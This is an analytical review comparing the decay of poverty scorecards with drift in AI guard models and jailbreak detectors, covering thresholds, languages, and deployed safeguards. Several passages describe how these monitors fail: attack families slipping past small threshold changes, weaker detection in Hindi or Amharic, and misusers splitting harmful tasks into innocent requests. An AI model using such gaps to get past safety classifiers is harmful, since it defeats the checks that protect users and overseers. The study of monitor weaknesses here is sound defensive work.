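A gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, had the lowest error when the model and its data were fresh, but it decayed in much the same way as the other methods, and the simpler linear models decayed slightly more slowly. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* draws a related lesson from an international contest to estimate poverty from surveys without consumption data. As its title suggests, a model that does best within one year can be wrong in another, so a team that chooses its model using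 held-out data from the same year has not tested how it will perform in later years.

Other estimates vary widely. Brown and colleagues' figures imply a loss of seven to nine points a year, but they tested their fresh formula on the same households they had used to fit it, which makes the baseline look too good and the later decline too steep. Two studies in Bolivia and Sri Lanka, covering one to three years, found little decay of either kind. *Moving targets* may understate the problem because it includes only households that interviewers found in every round. Its panels omit new households and those that moved away or broke up, which an old registry would often miss too.

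### A lead that disappeared within a year

A proxy means test can also lose its advantage over other methods. Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2023), in *The dynamics of poverty targeting*, compared one in Burkina Faso with community-based targeting, in which local people choose the recipients. The proxy means test was more accurate at the start, but the two methods did equally well when the researchers measured consumption again 12 and 30 months later.

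Their 2020 working paper, *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*, describes in more detail the real programme behind the comparison. In 2007 a health-insurance scheme in the Nouna district offered half-price premiums to the poorest 30% of households in each village and urban neighbourhood. Each community elected three informants, who separately sorted a deck of cards with one household on each. The researchers calculated which of the same households a proxy means test with 15 traits would have chosen.

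Programmes that pay cash make it hard to test how a scorecard ages, because the money changes who is poor. The Nouna insurance discount was worth only about 1% of a person's yearly consumption, and few eligible families bought the insurance. The later surveys therefore show roughly what would have happened without the programme.

Household consumption in Nouna was very unstable. Of the households in the poorest 30% in 2007, 53% were no longer in that group a year later. Random reshuffling would have produced a figure of 70%. Some of this movement is probably measurement error, but the instability means that even a carefully drawn-up list of poor households goes out of date quickly.

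The proxy means test's early lead is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested the formula on households from the same 2007 survey they had used to fit it. A formula fitted this way reflects some chance patterns in that year's data, and the accuracy gained from them does not carry over to later years. The working paper reported that the communities' choices were more accurate than the formula after 12 months, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.104). The published version reports no difference, which is the safer conclusion.

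The Nouna data give some support to the finding that a scorecard's weights go out of date more slowly than the recorded household traits. Hillebrecht and colleagues estimated the weights on 2007 traits that best predicted consumption in 2007, 2008 and 2009, and found no statistically significant differences between the three sets of weights. The sample was several hundred households, so the test could have missed moderate changes.

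The informants also knew things that the survey had not recorded. Adding their choices to 26 recorded traits improved predictions of poverty a year later by 25%, but did not improve predictions of current poverty. In the discussions before the card-sorting, people often mentioned whether a household's members were too ill to work or had no social network. A family with a sick breadwinner may still be eating normally this month but be poor by next year. Some of the apparent decay of a proxy means test may therefore come from a lack of information about the future.

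Hillebrecht and colleagues suggest fitting the formula to account for the delay between the survey and the benefits. If benefits will arrive a year after the survey, analysts can use last year's traits to predict this year's consumption. The study's panel was too small to show whether this helps.

### Fresh phone data and an old model in Haiti

Phone companies collect new call records every day, so these records seem to avoid data decay. In *Time Is (Not) Money*, Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024) tested whether a model based on such records stays accurate over time. They linked a 2018 household survey in Haiti to the call records of respondents who consented, and reached 505 of the same people by phone in 2021. They used 998 measures of phone use, such as the number of cell towers that a person's calls passed through, to predict a wealth index based on 14 household assets.

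Predictions from the first survey's model had a correlation of 0.438 with wealth at that time. When the same model used new phone records to predict wealth in the second survey, the correlation was 0.366. The model lost about 15–30% of its predictive power in just over two years, depending on the measure.

In the paper's results table, the model trained on the second survey had a correlation of only 0.318, below that of the old model. The abstract has the reverse, comparing the old model unfavourably with the new one. If an outdated formula had caused the loss, the new formula should have repaired it.

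| Model | Wealth predicted | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | first survey | 0.438 | 0.192 |
| First survey | second survey | 0.366 | 0.130 |
| Second survey | second survey | 0.318 | 0.101 |

One possible explanation is that phone records had become less informative about wealth. Haitians were moving to WhatsApp, where the phone company can record how much data they use but not whom they call. The COVID-19 pandemic also changed how people moved around and used their phones, and whether they kept their possessions. The second survey took place by phone, which may have made its measure of wealth less reliable.

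The comparison may also have favoured the old model. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues trained it on the same 505 people whose later wealth it predicted, but they tested the new model on people left out of its training. Someone who was rich and made many calls in 2018 was often still rich and making many calls in 2021. *Moving targets* avoided this problem by keeping training and test households separate. The Haiti study is good evidence that a score can lose accuracy even with fresh inputs, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss was model decay.

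### Why roofs miss sudden poverty

Suppose the main earner in the invented Myanmar family, which scored 28, loses their job. The family's consumption may fall by half within a month, but an interviewer who visited the morning after the job loss would record the same answers, and the score would still be 28. The score stays the same because losing the job doesn't change the traits the scorecard records. This is different from the two kinds of decay, since the facts are current and the formula may be new.

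Researchers at the World Bank describe this failure in survey-to-survey imputation, in which analysts fit a formula to an old survey with consumption data and use it to estimate poverty in a newer survey that lacks such data. The formula's inputs are housing, assets, education and household size, which barely change when a shock cuts consumption, so the model predicts no change in poverty. The researchers found that this affects all kinds of models in similar ways, because no algorithm can recover information missing from its inputs.

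Refitting the formula helps with one part of the problem. If food prices jump, a new survey might find that 60% of households scoring 28 are now poor, up from 42%. A new table would correct the estimated poverty rate but would not improve the ranking of households. It would still give every family with that score a 60% chance of being poor, including those who grow their own food and hardly noticed the price rise.

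Phone records change faster than roofs, but they also seem to be poor at identifying short-term hardship. In 2026, Aiken, Blumenstock, Milusheva and colleagues tested how well phone records predicted several measures of well-being in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The predictions had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.59 with long-term wealth and 0.04 to 0.54 with consumption. Short-term conditions such as food security were difficult to predict. Frequent data are therefore not enough to find the newly poor. A programme also needs inputs that change when a family gets into trouble, such as illness or lost work, but officials often leave these out of the formula because they are harder to verify than a roof.

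### Carrying a formula across a border

Analysts normally build each scorecard from one country's national survey, as Kshirsagar and colleagues describe. The right weight for a trait depends on local prices, public services and climate. For example, an electricity connection is a very weak indicator of a family's income where the government has connected every house.

Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, tested whether a model trained to estimate wealth in one country also works in another, using phone records instead of a household scorecard. He had data on 856 people in Rwanda, surveyed by phone in 2009, and 1,234 people in Afghanistan, surveyed in person in 2015. The same method could estimate wealth in each country when the model was trained on local data, but a model trained in one country could not estimate wealth in the other. The surveys were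 six years apart, so the passage of time may have contributed to the failure as well as the difference between countries.

A formula can also fail when a programme uses it in only one part of the country it came from. In the four-country phone study, accuracy was 20–70% higher in nationally representative samples than in samples from only towns or only the countryside. This is probably because urban and rural people differ greatly, so a model can score well on a national sample by separating the two.

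In the Haiti study's larger first-wave sample, the rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.37 overall but only 0.04 among rural people. The sample included only 124 rural people, so the exact rural figure is uncertain. But an agency that trusted the overall figure and used the predictions to choose recipients within rural Haiti would have been choosing almost at random.

### How accurate a fresh scorecard is

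Kidd and other critics of proxy means tests argue that the tests make large errors even when new. Aiken's dissertation reports typical error rates of 35–55% for programmes aimed at the poorest 20% of households, and notes that some evaluations have found targeting with such measures to be no better than giving the benefit to everyone. In the critics' view, faster updates would not make the tests good enough, and some would rather pay everyone in a broad category, such as all older people.

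The panel evidence supports the critics on the relative size of the two problems. Error starts at 42.4% and rises by 1.7 points a year, so after five years ageing accounts for only about a sixth of the total error, and the rest was present from the start.

If a programme chose 30% of households by lottery, 70% of its places would go to the wrong families. In the draft of *Moving targets*, fresh formulas had an average error of 37.1% for a programme of that size, so they avoided nearly half of the lottery's mistakes. Five years without an update would raise the error to about 46% and undo about a quarter of that gain.

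Defenders of proxy means tests reply that the realistic alternatives are often no better. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found that proxy means tests in Bangladesh and Togo were more accurate than either phone-based or community-based targeting. Aiken's dissertation reports that in earlier studies their error rates were 10–13% lower than those of community selection. It also cites several papers in which differences of this size had a negligible effect on projected poverty, which weakens the cases for and against proxy means tests equally.

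Most such comparisons use a fresh proxy means test, which programmes rarely have. The Burkina Faso study suggests that the test's lead over community selection can disappear within a year. Aiken and colleagues make a similar calculation for phone data. In one earlier study, a fresh test had an error rate ten points lower than a phone-based method. Losing 1.7 points a year, that lead would be gone after about six years. This assumes that someone keeps the phone model up to date, and the Haiti results suggest that even updating it may not preserve its accuracy.

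The usual accuracy measures also don't account for where a wrongly classified household stands in the distribution, as Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023) point out in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*. Missing a family just below the poverty line counts the same as missing one that can't afford food. The critics' figures therefore exaggerate the harm if most of the errors are near the line, and understate it if a large share of them are newly destitute families.

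The defenders have the stronger argument about which method to use for choosing households, at least while the data are recent. But showing that one method beats another doesn't settle whether to choose households at all. A universal benefit avoids excluding poor people but spreads the same budget over many more recipients.

### Stored scores and fresh requests

An AI risk classifier that scores each request works on text the user has just written, so its inputs have no time to become outdated. Data decay, the larger problem for poverty targeting, mostly affects facts and scores a company stores about an account. Suppose a company gives an account a low risk score because its owner is a biologist, and the owner later sells the account. The score is now wrong, even if the classifier hasn't changed and would judge the new owner correctly from scratch.

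The poverty evidence suggests updating the data behind these stored scores as well as the model. A company can also follow Hillebrecht and colleagues' suggestion to train the model on data as old as the data it will use in practice. If the company refreshes account records every six months, it should evaluate the score on records up to six months old, not only on same-day records.

Model decay affects both stored scores and per-request classifiers. It was the smaller part of the problem in *Moving targets*, but that should give AI companies little reassurance. The 0.65-point figure comes from programmes that select a fixed share of households, whereas a company that blocks every request above a threshold can flag far too many or too few if all the scores drift together. The nearly equal split for R² is a better guide for such a company, because R² falls when predictions drift up or down as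 a group.

The Haiti study is the closest match to a per-request classifier because it applied an old model to new inputs. Retraining did not restore the lost accuracy, perhaps because the useful information had moved to WhatsApp. An AI company could face a similar problem if misusers began to split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests. A classifier that scored each request separately would then have less information, however recently it had been trained, and would need the whole conversation or the account's history as input. The company would have to store facts about its users and keep those up to date too.

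## Benchmark experiments on guard models in new settings

Researchers who study AI risk classifiers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of requests or replies already labelled as harmful or harmless. They apply a finished classifier, unchanged, to labelled cases that differ from its original data, for example because the requests come from real users or are in Hindi. These experiments cost little, and other researchers can repeat them exactly. Their main weakness is that few benchmarks are random samples of any company's traffic.

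### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector's threshold stays calibrated when the harmless traffic changes. They used four open chat models and five detectors, four that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity and a simpler one that flags unusual text. To set each threshold, they scored 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and chose the value that 5% of them (ten prompts) exceeded. They then applied the same threshold to 500 harmless prompts from the ToxicChat collection, which real people had typed into a chatbot.

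One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's path through the chat model's layers with those of 1,600 stored examples. It flagged close to 5% of Dolly prompts it had not seen, but between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the chat model. The other detectors had the same problem to varying degrees. On the real conversations in WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts.

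A change in prevalence can't explain this, because the false-positive rate counts only harmless prompts. The mix of harmless prompts had changed, and real users' prompts got higher scores than Dolly's. Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless examples that two of the detectors stored or trained on, so new Dolly prompts looked especially safe to them. Classifiers trained on synthetic text, as Anthropic's are, could have the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model, warns that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it will be on real traffic.

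Two hundred prompts is a small sample for setting a threshold, and chance alone could push a 5% target up to about 9%. Most of the rates were higher than that. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on 200 real prompts, it flagged fewer harmless prompts than the Dolly threshold did, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Thresholds also transferred better between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either. A company launching a new product would probably get a better threshold by using a few hundred real prompts from another product than by writing its own.

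Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table gives the results for a linear probe, the detector in the study closest to the probes that Anthropic and Google have described.

| Chat model | Harmless real prompts flagged, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, threshold reset on real prompts |
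|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The reset lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points, but the probe had reached the higher detection rates only by flagging two to four times as many harmless prompts as it was supposed to. A company that read "95% detection at 5% false positives" in an evaluation on curated prompts would never have gotten both rates at once in deployment.

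Detection can also change abruptly in ways that averages don't show. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. Attacks in a family resemble each other, so their scores bunch together, and a small change in the threshold can make the detector miss all of them. At a stricter target of 1% false positives, none of the internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average. These detectors still ranked attacks above harmless prompts very well. MTK on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.96, meaning a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time.

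Adding examples of the missed attacks to MTK's stored set had mixed results. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 examples with ones resembling the attack family MTK missed most, and reset the threshold each time. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family didn't improve, and detection of the others fell from 47% to under 10%. A team that adds examples for one family therefore has to retest every family at the threshold it will use.

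The four chat models are small and most are several years old, so the exact figures won't apply to a current product. The error will probably be in the same direction, though, because it comes from the difference between curated and real prompts.

Guard models vary in much the same way when one threshold is used for many kinds of traffic. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, applied a single decision rule to six English benchmarks of chatbot replies. Their guard flagged none of the harmless replies in HarmBench, 4.9% of those in WildGuardTest and 27.0% of those in Aegis 2.0. A separate threshold for each benchmark would have improved average accuracy, but they decided against it because in deployment there is no way to tell which kind of traffic a request belongs to. The benchmarks also define harm differently, so some of the 27% reflects disagreement about policy.

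Lenin and colleagues also tried to reduce false alarms through training, by relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false-positive rate, but the guard missed an additional 17% of harmful replies because it had begun to classify whole topics as safe.

### Recalibrating with the wrong data

Resetting a threshold requires data from the new traffic. A team without any may try to correct the scores using data it already has, or no data at all. Liu and colleagues tested three such corrections on nine guard models and twelve public benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*.

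The uncorrected guards were well calibrated on some benchmarks and badly calibrated on others. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on another set of prompts. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful requests, so a guard that confidently called everything harmful would have a very low error on it, even though it would be badly calibrated on harmless traffic.

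The first correction was temperature scaling. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature using XSTest, a small set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, and applied it to the other benchmarks. For the original Llama Guard, this cut the error on XSTest itself from 20.5% to 9.4%. Across the other six prompt benchmarks, the average error fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%, and it rose on two of them.

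A later study suggests that the choice of data was much of the problem. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. Calibration error fell to between about a sixth and a third of its original size. The comparison is loose because these were not guard models, but temperature scaling seems to work well when the fitting data come from the same mixture as the test data and poorly when they don't. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a temperature fitted on those items would not calibrate the scores for traffic in which harm is rare.

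The second correction, contextual calibration, needs no data. It has the guard judge a blank prompt, treats any preference for one label as bias, and rescales all scores so that the blank prompt would be rated equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This slightly reduced the average error on prompts for five of the six guards, but raised it from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard, which had been the best calibrated.

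WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, which is sensible because a blank prompt is safe. To bring that figure to 50%, the correction multiplies every prompt's odds of being harmful by 99.5/0.5, or about 200. This raises a harm score of 0.01 to about 0.67. On the two benchmarks made up entirely of harmful requests, the correction reduced the calibration error to almost zero. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which also contains harmless text, it raised the error from 33.8% to 58.7%. In real traffic, where most requests are harmless, it would probably cause many false alarms.

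The third correction, batch calibration, does the same with the average score over a batch of unlabelled traffic. It assumes that a high or low average reflects bias rather than common or rare harm. This assumption failed on the harmful-only sets, where Llama Guard 3's error rose from 7.6% to 24.9% on one and from 8.8% to 23.3% on the other. It would fail in the opposite direction on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare. If the average score were 0.01, the correction would multiply every request's odds of harm by 99. As with the label-shift estimators, a team can't determine from unlabelled data whether the scores or the traffic have changed, and correcting for the wrong one can be worse than leaving the scores alone.

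### Changing only the language

A guard built and tested mainly in English moves to a new population when people write to it in another language. In most comparisons, the topics and style of the requests change too. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, changed only the language. They tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as sending a payment, against the user's request. They took 1,220 labelled actions arising from 58 requests and translated only the requests, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Several guards, including Claude Sonnet 5, were run only on the first three languages. To measure how much the guards' decisions vary without translation, they also made trivial changes to the spacing in the English originals.

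The effect of the request's language was modest on average and varied with the guard's size. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions. The worst, Nemotron 3.5 30B, blocked 4.7 percentage points more of them in German and 5.0 more in Amharic, but hardly changed in French. Some smaller guards instead missed more attacks, up to 7.4 points more in Amharic. The strongest commercial models barely changed.

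One of those models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict on all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the user's request. It was insensitive to language because it judged the action without using the request. Ignoring the request made it stable in this test, but could be a weakness where the same action is harmless for one user and harmful for another.

The harm also fell mostly on a few requests. Translating one long instruction into Turkish made the guard model TS-Guard block 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12% in English. Someone making that request in Turkish would find the agent almost unusable, even though the guard's overall false-positive rate rose by only 2.8 percentage points.

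The design is partly artificial because only the request changed language, while the agent's notes and the documents it read stayed in English. The extra changes of verdict occurred mostly at steps where the agent had restated the request in English, which suggests that the guards were partly reacting to the mismatch between languages. The effect might be larger or smaller for a Turkish user whose emails and files are also in Turkish.

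### Translated tests and native speakers

Lenin and colleagues compared the error rates of the multilingual version of their guard across 17 languages, using PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark with the same 1,709 conversations in each language.

| Language or group | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% |
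| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% |

About 280 of the replies in each language are harmful, so the guard missed roughly 63 in Hindi and 13 in English. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of many languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. With 20 languages, 200 cases in each and a true error rate of 10% in every language, they found an expected gap of 7.9 points. The gap here is 17.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

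Hindi has the worst rates of both false alarms and missed harmful replies, so a new threshold would be of limited help. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let through even more harmful replies, and lowering it would do the opposite. The guard is worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones in Hindi than in the other languages, and only better training data or a better model can fix that.

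The figures may still overstate how well the guard would perform with real Hindi speakers. Lenin and colleagues generated corrective training data from the guard's failures on the same benchmark. The benchmark is also largely translated from English, as is much of the guard's training data, so the guard was tested on the same kind of translated text it was trained on.

Translated tests may understate the gap between languages for several reasons. Translators, especially machines, produce standard, tidy sentences, whereas real users write slang, mix languages and often type one language in another's script. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *BabelSafe* that translation often loses expressions and cultural meanings that determine whether a sentence is harmful. A translated benchmark also contains only the topics that came up in English, so it omits, for example, scams that work only in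 India and harmless Hindi jokes that sound threatening when taken literally. However, a clumsy translation can make the gap look larger by obscuring the meaning or making the original label wrong. Evaluators therefore have to check the direction of the error against text that native speakers wrote.

Sabadin and colleagues ran such a check in eleven languages, using hate-speech tests that native speakers had written or validated. Some cases are hateful but contain no slur or insult. Others are harmless but share words with hate speech, for example because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The researchers tested five open systems on both kinds. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless cases flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful cases missed.

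| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 / 42 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| French | 42 / 54 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Portuguese | 58 / 25 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| Arabic | 44 / 52 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58 / 19 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The toxicity classifier's threshold was poorly calibrated across French and Portuguese. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same cut-off of 0.5 flagged more harmless cases in Portuguese and missed more hate in French. A separate threshold for each language would even this out, but the classifier still wouldn't be useful on these cases, because its ranking of hateful against harmless cases was close to chance in both languages.

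Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hate in Hindi. It also had its lowest false-positive rate in Hindi, flagging 20% of harmless cases compared with 26% in English, because it recognised so little of the language. A company that looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that the model treats Hindi speakers best, so evaluations need to report each language's detection rate alongside its false-positive rate.

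Larger models didn't close the gap. Average AUC across nine languages, where 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers who labelled the same cases scored 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure, so the cases were readable.

PolyGuard is a useful comparison because its developers trained it on Arabic and Hindi. Zhao and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.89 on prompts from PolyGuardPrompts, the translated benchmark. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect. On the native-written hate-speech cases, its AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Some of that difference must come from the task, since PolyGuard was built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. But the same mismatch exists in English,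 where its AUC was 0.87.

The harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so the high false-positive rates in the table are not estimates for ordinary traffic. The hateful cases come from only about 20 sentence templates per language, which makes small differences between languages unreliable. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since all three are connected with a company that develops a different kind of detector. Their comparison uses public data and open models, so others can check it.

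### When the policy changes too

Zhao and colleagues avoided translation. They collected 17 regulatory documents in 13 language settings, had a language model extract safety rules from each in the original language, and generated requests that broke or respected those rules. Some requests are simple, while others hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language and refer to local institutions.

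Two existing guards missed most of the simple violations in BabelSafe. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model caught 44% of them and 4% of the disguised ones, although it had an F1 of 0.85 on the translated prompts. OpenAI's free moderation model caught about 1% of the simple violations. Neither model produced many false alarms.

Much of this drop is concept shift rather than an effect of language, because the definition of harm changed too. English is one of the 13 settings, and the rules include obligations on people who develop or deploy AI systems, which ordinary guards were never meant to enforce.

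The results for gpt-oss-safeguard support this reading. The model takes a written policy as part of its input, and Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each request. It caught 94% of the simple violations and 72% of the disguised ones, though it is also larger than most of the other guards, so the rule may not fully explain these results. It wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless simple requests, compared with 6% for Qwen3Guard. A guard that accepts a written policy may be quicker to adapt than one that needs retraining, but someone still has to set its threshold using harmless requests under the new policy.

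Hu's results support the same conclusion. On identical items, dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models and were better calibrated, but several missed more harmful content in areas their documentation didn't cover. A company should therefore compare its own policy with the guard's before adjusting the threshold. The BabelSafe labels also have limits, since five language models supplied them and human annotators agreed with them 82% of the time.

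### Older and newer language

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, labelled for hate speech, and scored each year separately. Most models were worse at identifying hateful posts from later years, and the researchers argue that the models relied on old associations between words and hate. GPT-4o performed best, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022.

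F1 is a poor measure for this purpose because it includes precision, which falls when hateful posts become rarer. The published scores of one small model, FLAN-T5-small, suggest that they did become rarer. Its F1 on hateful posts was zero in every year, evidently because it called everything harmless. When a model does that, its F1 on harmless posts is 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 therefore imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to about 29%.

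With those shares, one can work out GPT-4o's detection and false-positive rates from its two F1 scores.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of posts (implied) | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o's F1 on harmless posts | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Detection rate (implied) | 81% | 81% |
| False-positive rate (implied) | 31% | 36% |

GPT-4o's detection rate didn't fall. Its false-positive rate rose by about five points, but this could be chance because the early years have few posts. Most of the drop in F1 came from the change in prevalence. Other models got worse. By the same calculation, FLAN-T5-xl's detection rate fell from about 74% to 66%, and its false-positive rate rose from about 23% to 30%. So the study contains some evidence of decay over five years, but much less than its headline scores suggest.

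In a second experiment that doesn't have this problem, the same researchers replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word or phrase of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The correct label stayed the same, so every changed verdict indicated instability. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences, and GPT-4o did so on 9%. Unlike Demirkiran and Ernstberger, they didn't control for how often a trivial edit changes a verdict, so new vocabulary may account for only part of these changes.

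In the same study, models that ranked high on standard hate-speech benchmarks didn't tend to rank high on the dated posts. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but with only about 20 models, the uncertainty ranges included zero. The study is therefore too small to settle whether a standard benchmark predicts how a classifier will cope with newer language.

### A new host model

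A probe takes its input from another model's internal activity, so replacing that model changes the numbers the probe receives for the same text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added artificial noise to the embeddings of 2,000 test comments, half of them toxic, without changing the classifier.

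An amount of noise that Sahoo and colleagues describe as very small reduced the classifier to guessing. Across the full range of noise they tested, its expected calibration error rose from 6.1% to 26.9% in their calibration curves, but from 1.2% to 22.6% in the paper's text. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy dropped to 52%, so someone monitoring only confidence could have missed the failure.

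The noise was much larger than the paper's description suggests. The paper equates a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree in the embedding, but its formula for the main type of noise adds a separate random amount to each of 896 dimensions. Noise of 0.02 in every dimension has a total length of about 0.6 (0.02 × √896), compared with 1 for the embedding, and would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. At the highest level, 0.15, the noise would be more than four times as long as the embedding. If the experiment followed the formula, the 26.9% figure is for a classifier whose input was mostly random.

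Sahoo and colleagues tested no real update, and they acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently from those in the experiment. A new model version might rearrange its embeddings systematically, which could be worse for the old classifier or almost harmless. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an update would break a classifier. Their advice to retrain such classifiers at every model update is still sensible, because retraining a simple classifier takes little work once a team has labelled examples.

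The calibration of guards that judge a chatbot's replies also depends on which chatbot wrote them. Liu and colleagues took a set of jailbreak prompts with replies from ten chat models and measured each guard's calibration separately for each chat model. WildGuard's expected calibration error ranged from 9.2% on replies from Qwen to 37.3% on those from Koala. Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2, which is related to the models that wrote the replies in its training data, to 49.4% on Solar. The set has few replies from each model, so some of this spread is noise. The differences are still large enough that a company that changes its chat model should test its output classifier again, even if its users and their requests stay the same.

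### Rare harm, disputed labels and reactions to blocking

Harmful content is far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic. Half of Hu's items and 16.6% of the replies in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful. At 16.6% prevalence, the error rates in Lenin and colleagues' language table give a precision of about 80% in English and 55% in Hindi. If one reply in a thousand were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 2% in English and 0.6% in Hindi.

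Most benchmarks are also too small to test the thresholds that companies use. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false positives on 500 harmless prompts, which is enough to tell a 5% rate from a 20% rate. But a threshold meant to flag one harmless request in 2,000, as in Anthropic's production figure, would flag an average of 0.25 prompts in a set that size. The researchers would often see no false positives, whether the true rate was on target or several times too high.

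Wrong labels also limit what these experiments can show. If 2% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%, and a team that raises the threshold to lower that rate to 1% will let harmful prompts through. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an earlier version of their guard and judged that 19.4% involved a wrong label in the benchmark and 18.1% a disagreement about policy, with some overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from the same company, attributes most of that guard's apparent misses to wrong labels. Developers have an obvious interest in blaming the benchmark, so outside reviewers should repeat these counts.

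Tehabsim and colleagues had no such interest and still found the labels unreliable. They examined 40 chatbot outputs that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only three would actually help someone do harm. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The audit didn't cover the harmless prompts, so it doesn't undermine the finding that curated thresholds flag too many real users. But it does affect how to interpret the detection rates, which count attempted attacks. If most attacks that look successful produce nothing useful, a fall in detection from 95% to 70% could allow much less additional harm than it appears to.

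The prompts in a benchmark also stay the same whatever the classifier does. Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks and assumed that the attacker would not adapt to the detector, so their detection rates probably overstate how often a determined attacker would be caught. Harmless users also react to blocking. A biologist whose question is refused may reword it, split it into parts or switch to another company's model. Each reaction changes the mix of harmless requests that the company will use when it next sets its threshold.

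## Records from deployed AI safeguards

A company running a classifier on live traffic has to score whatever its users send, whereas a benchmark contains only requests that someone chose. The company's records are the closest AI equivalent of the household panels, but they are much less detailed because the company decides what to count and publish. One of the most detailed public records covers Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that passes flagged requests to a weaker one.

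### Fable 5 from launch to retraining

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company was no longer certain this was enough, because the new model was better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want its help with dangerous research. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Other classifiers covered cybersecurity and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. The company warned that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions.

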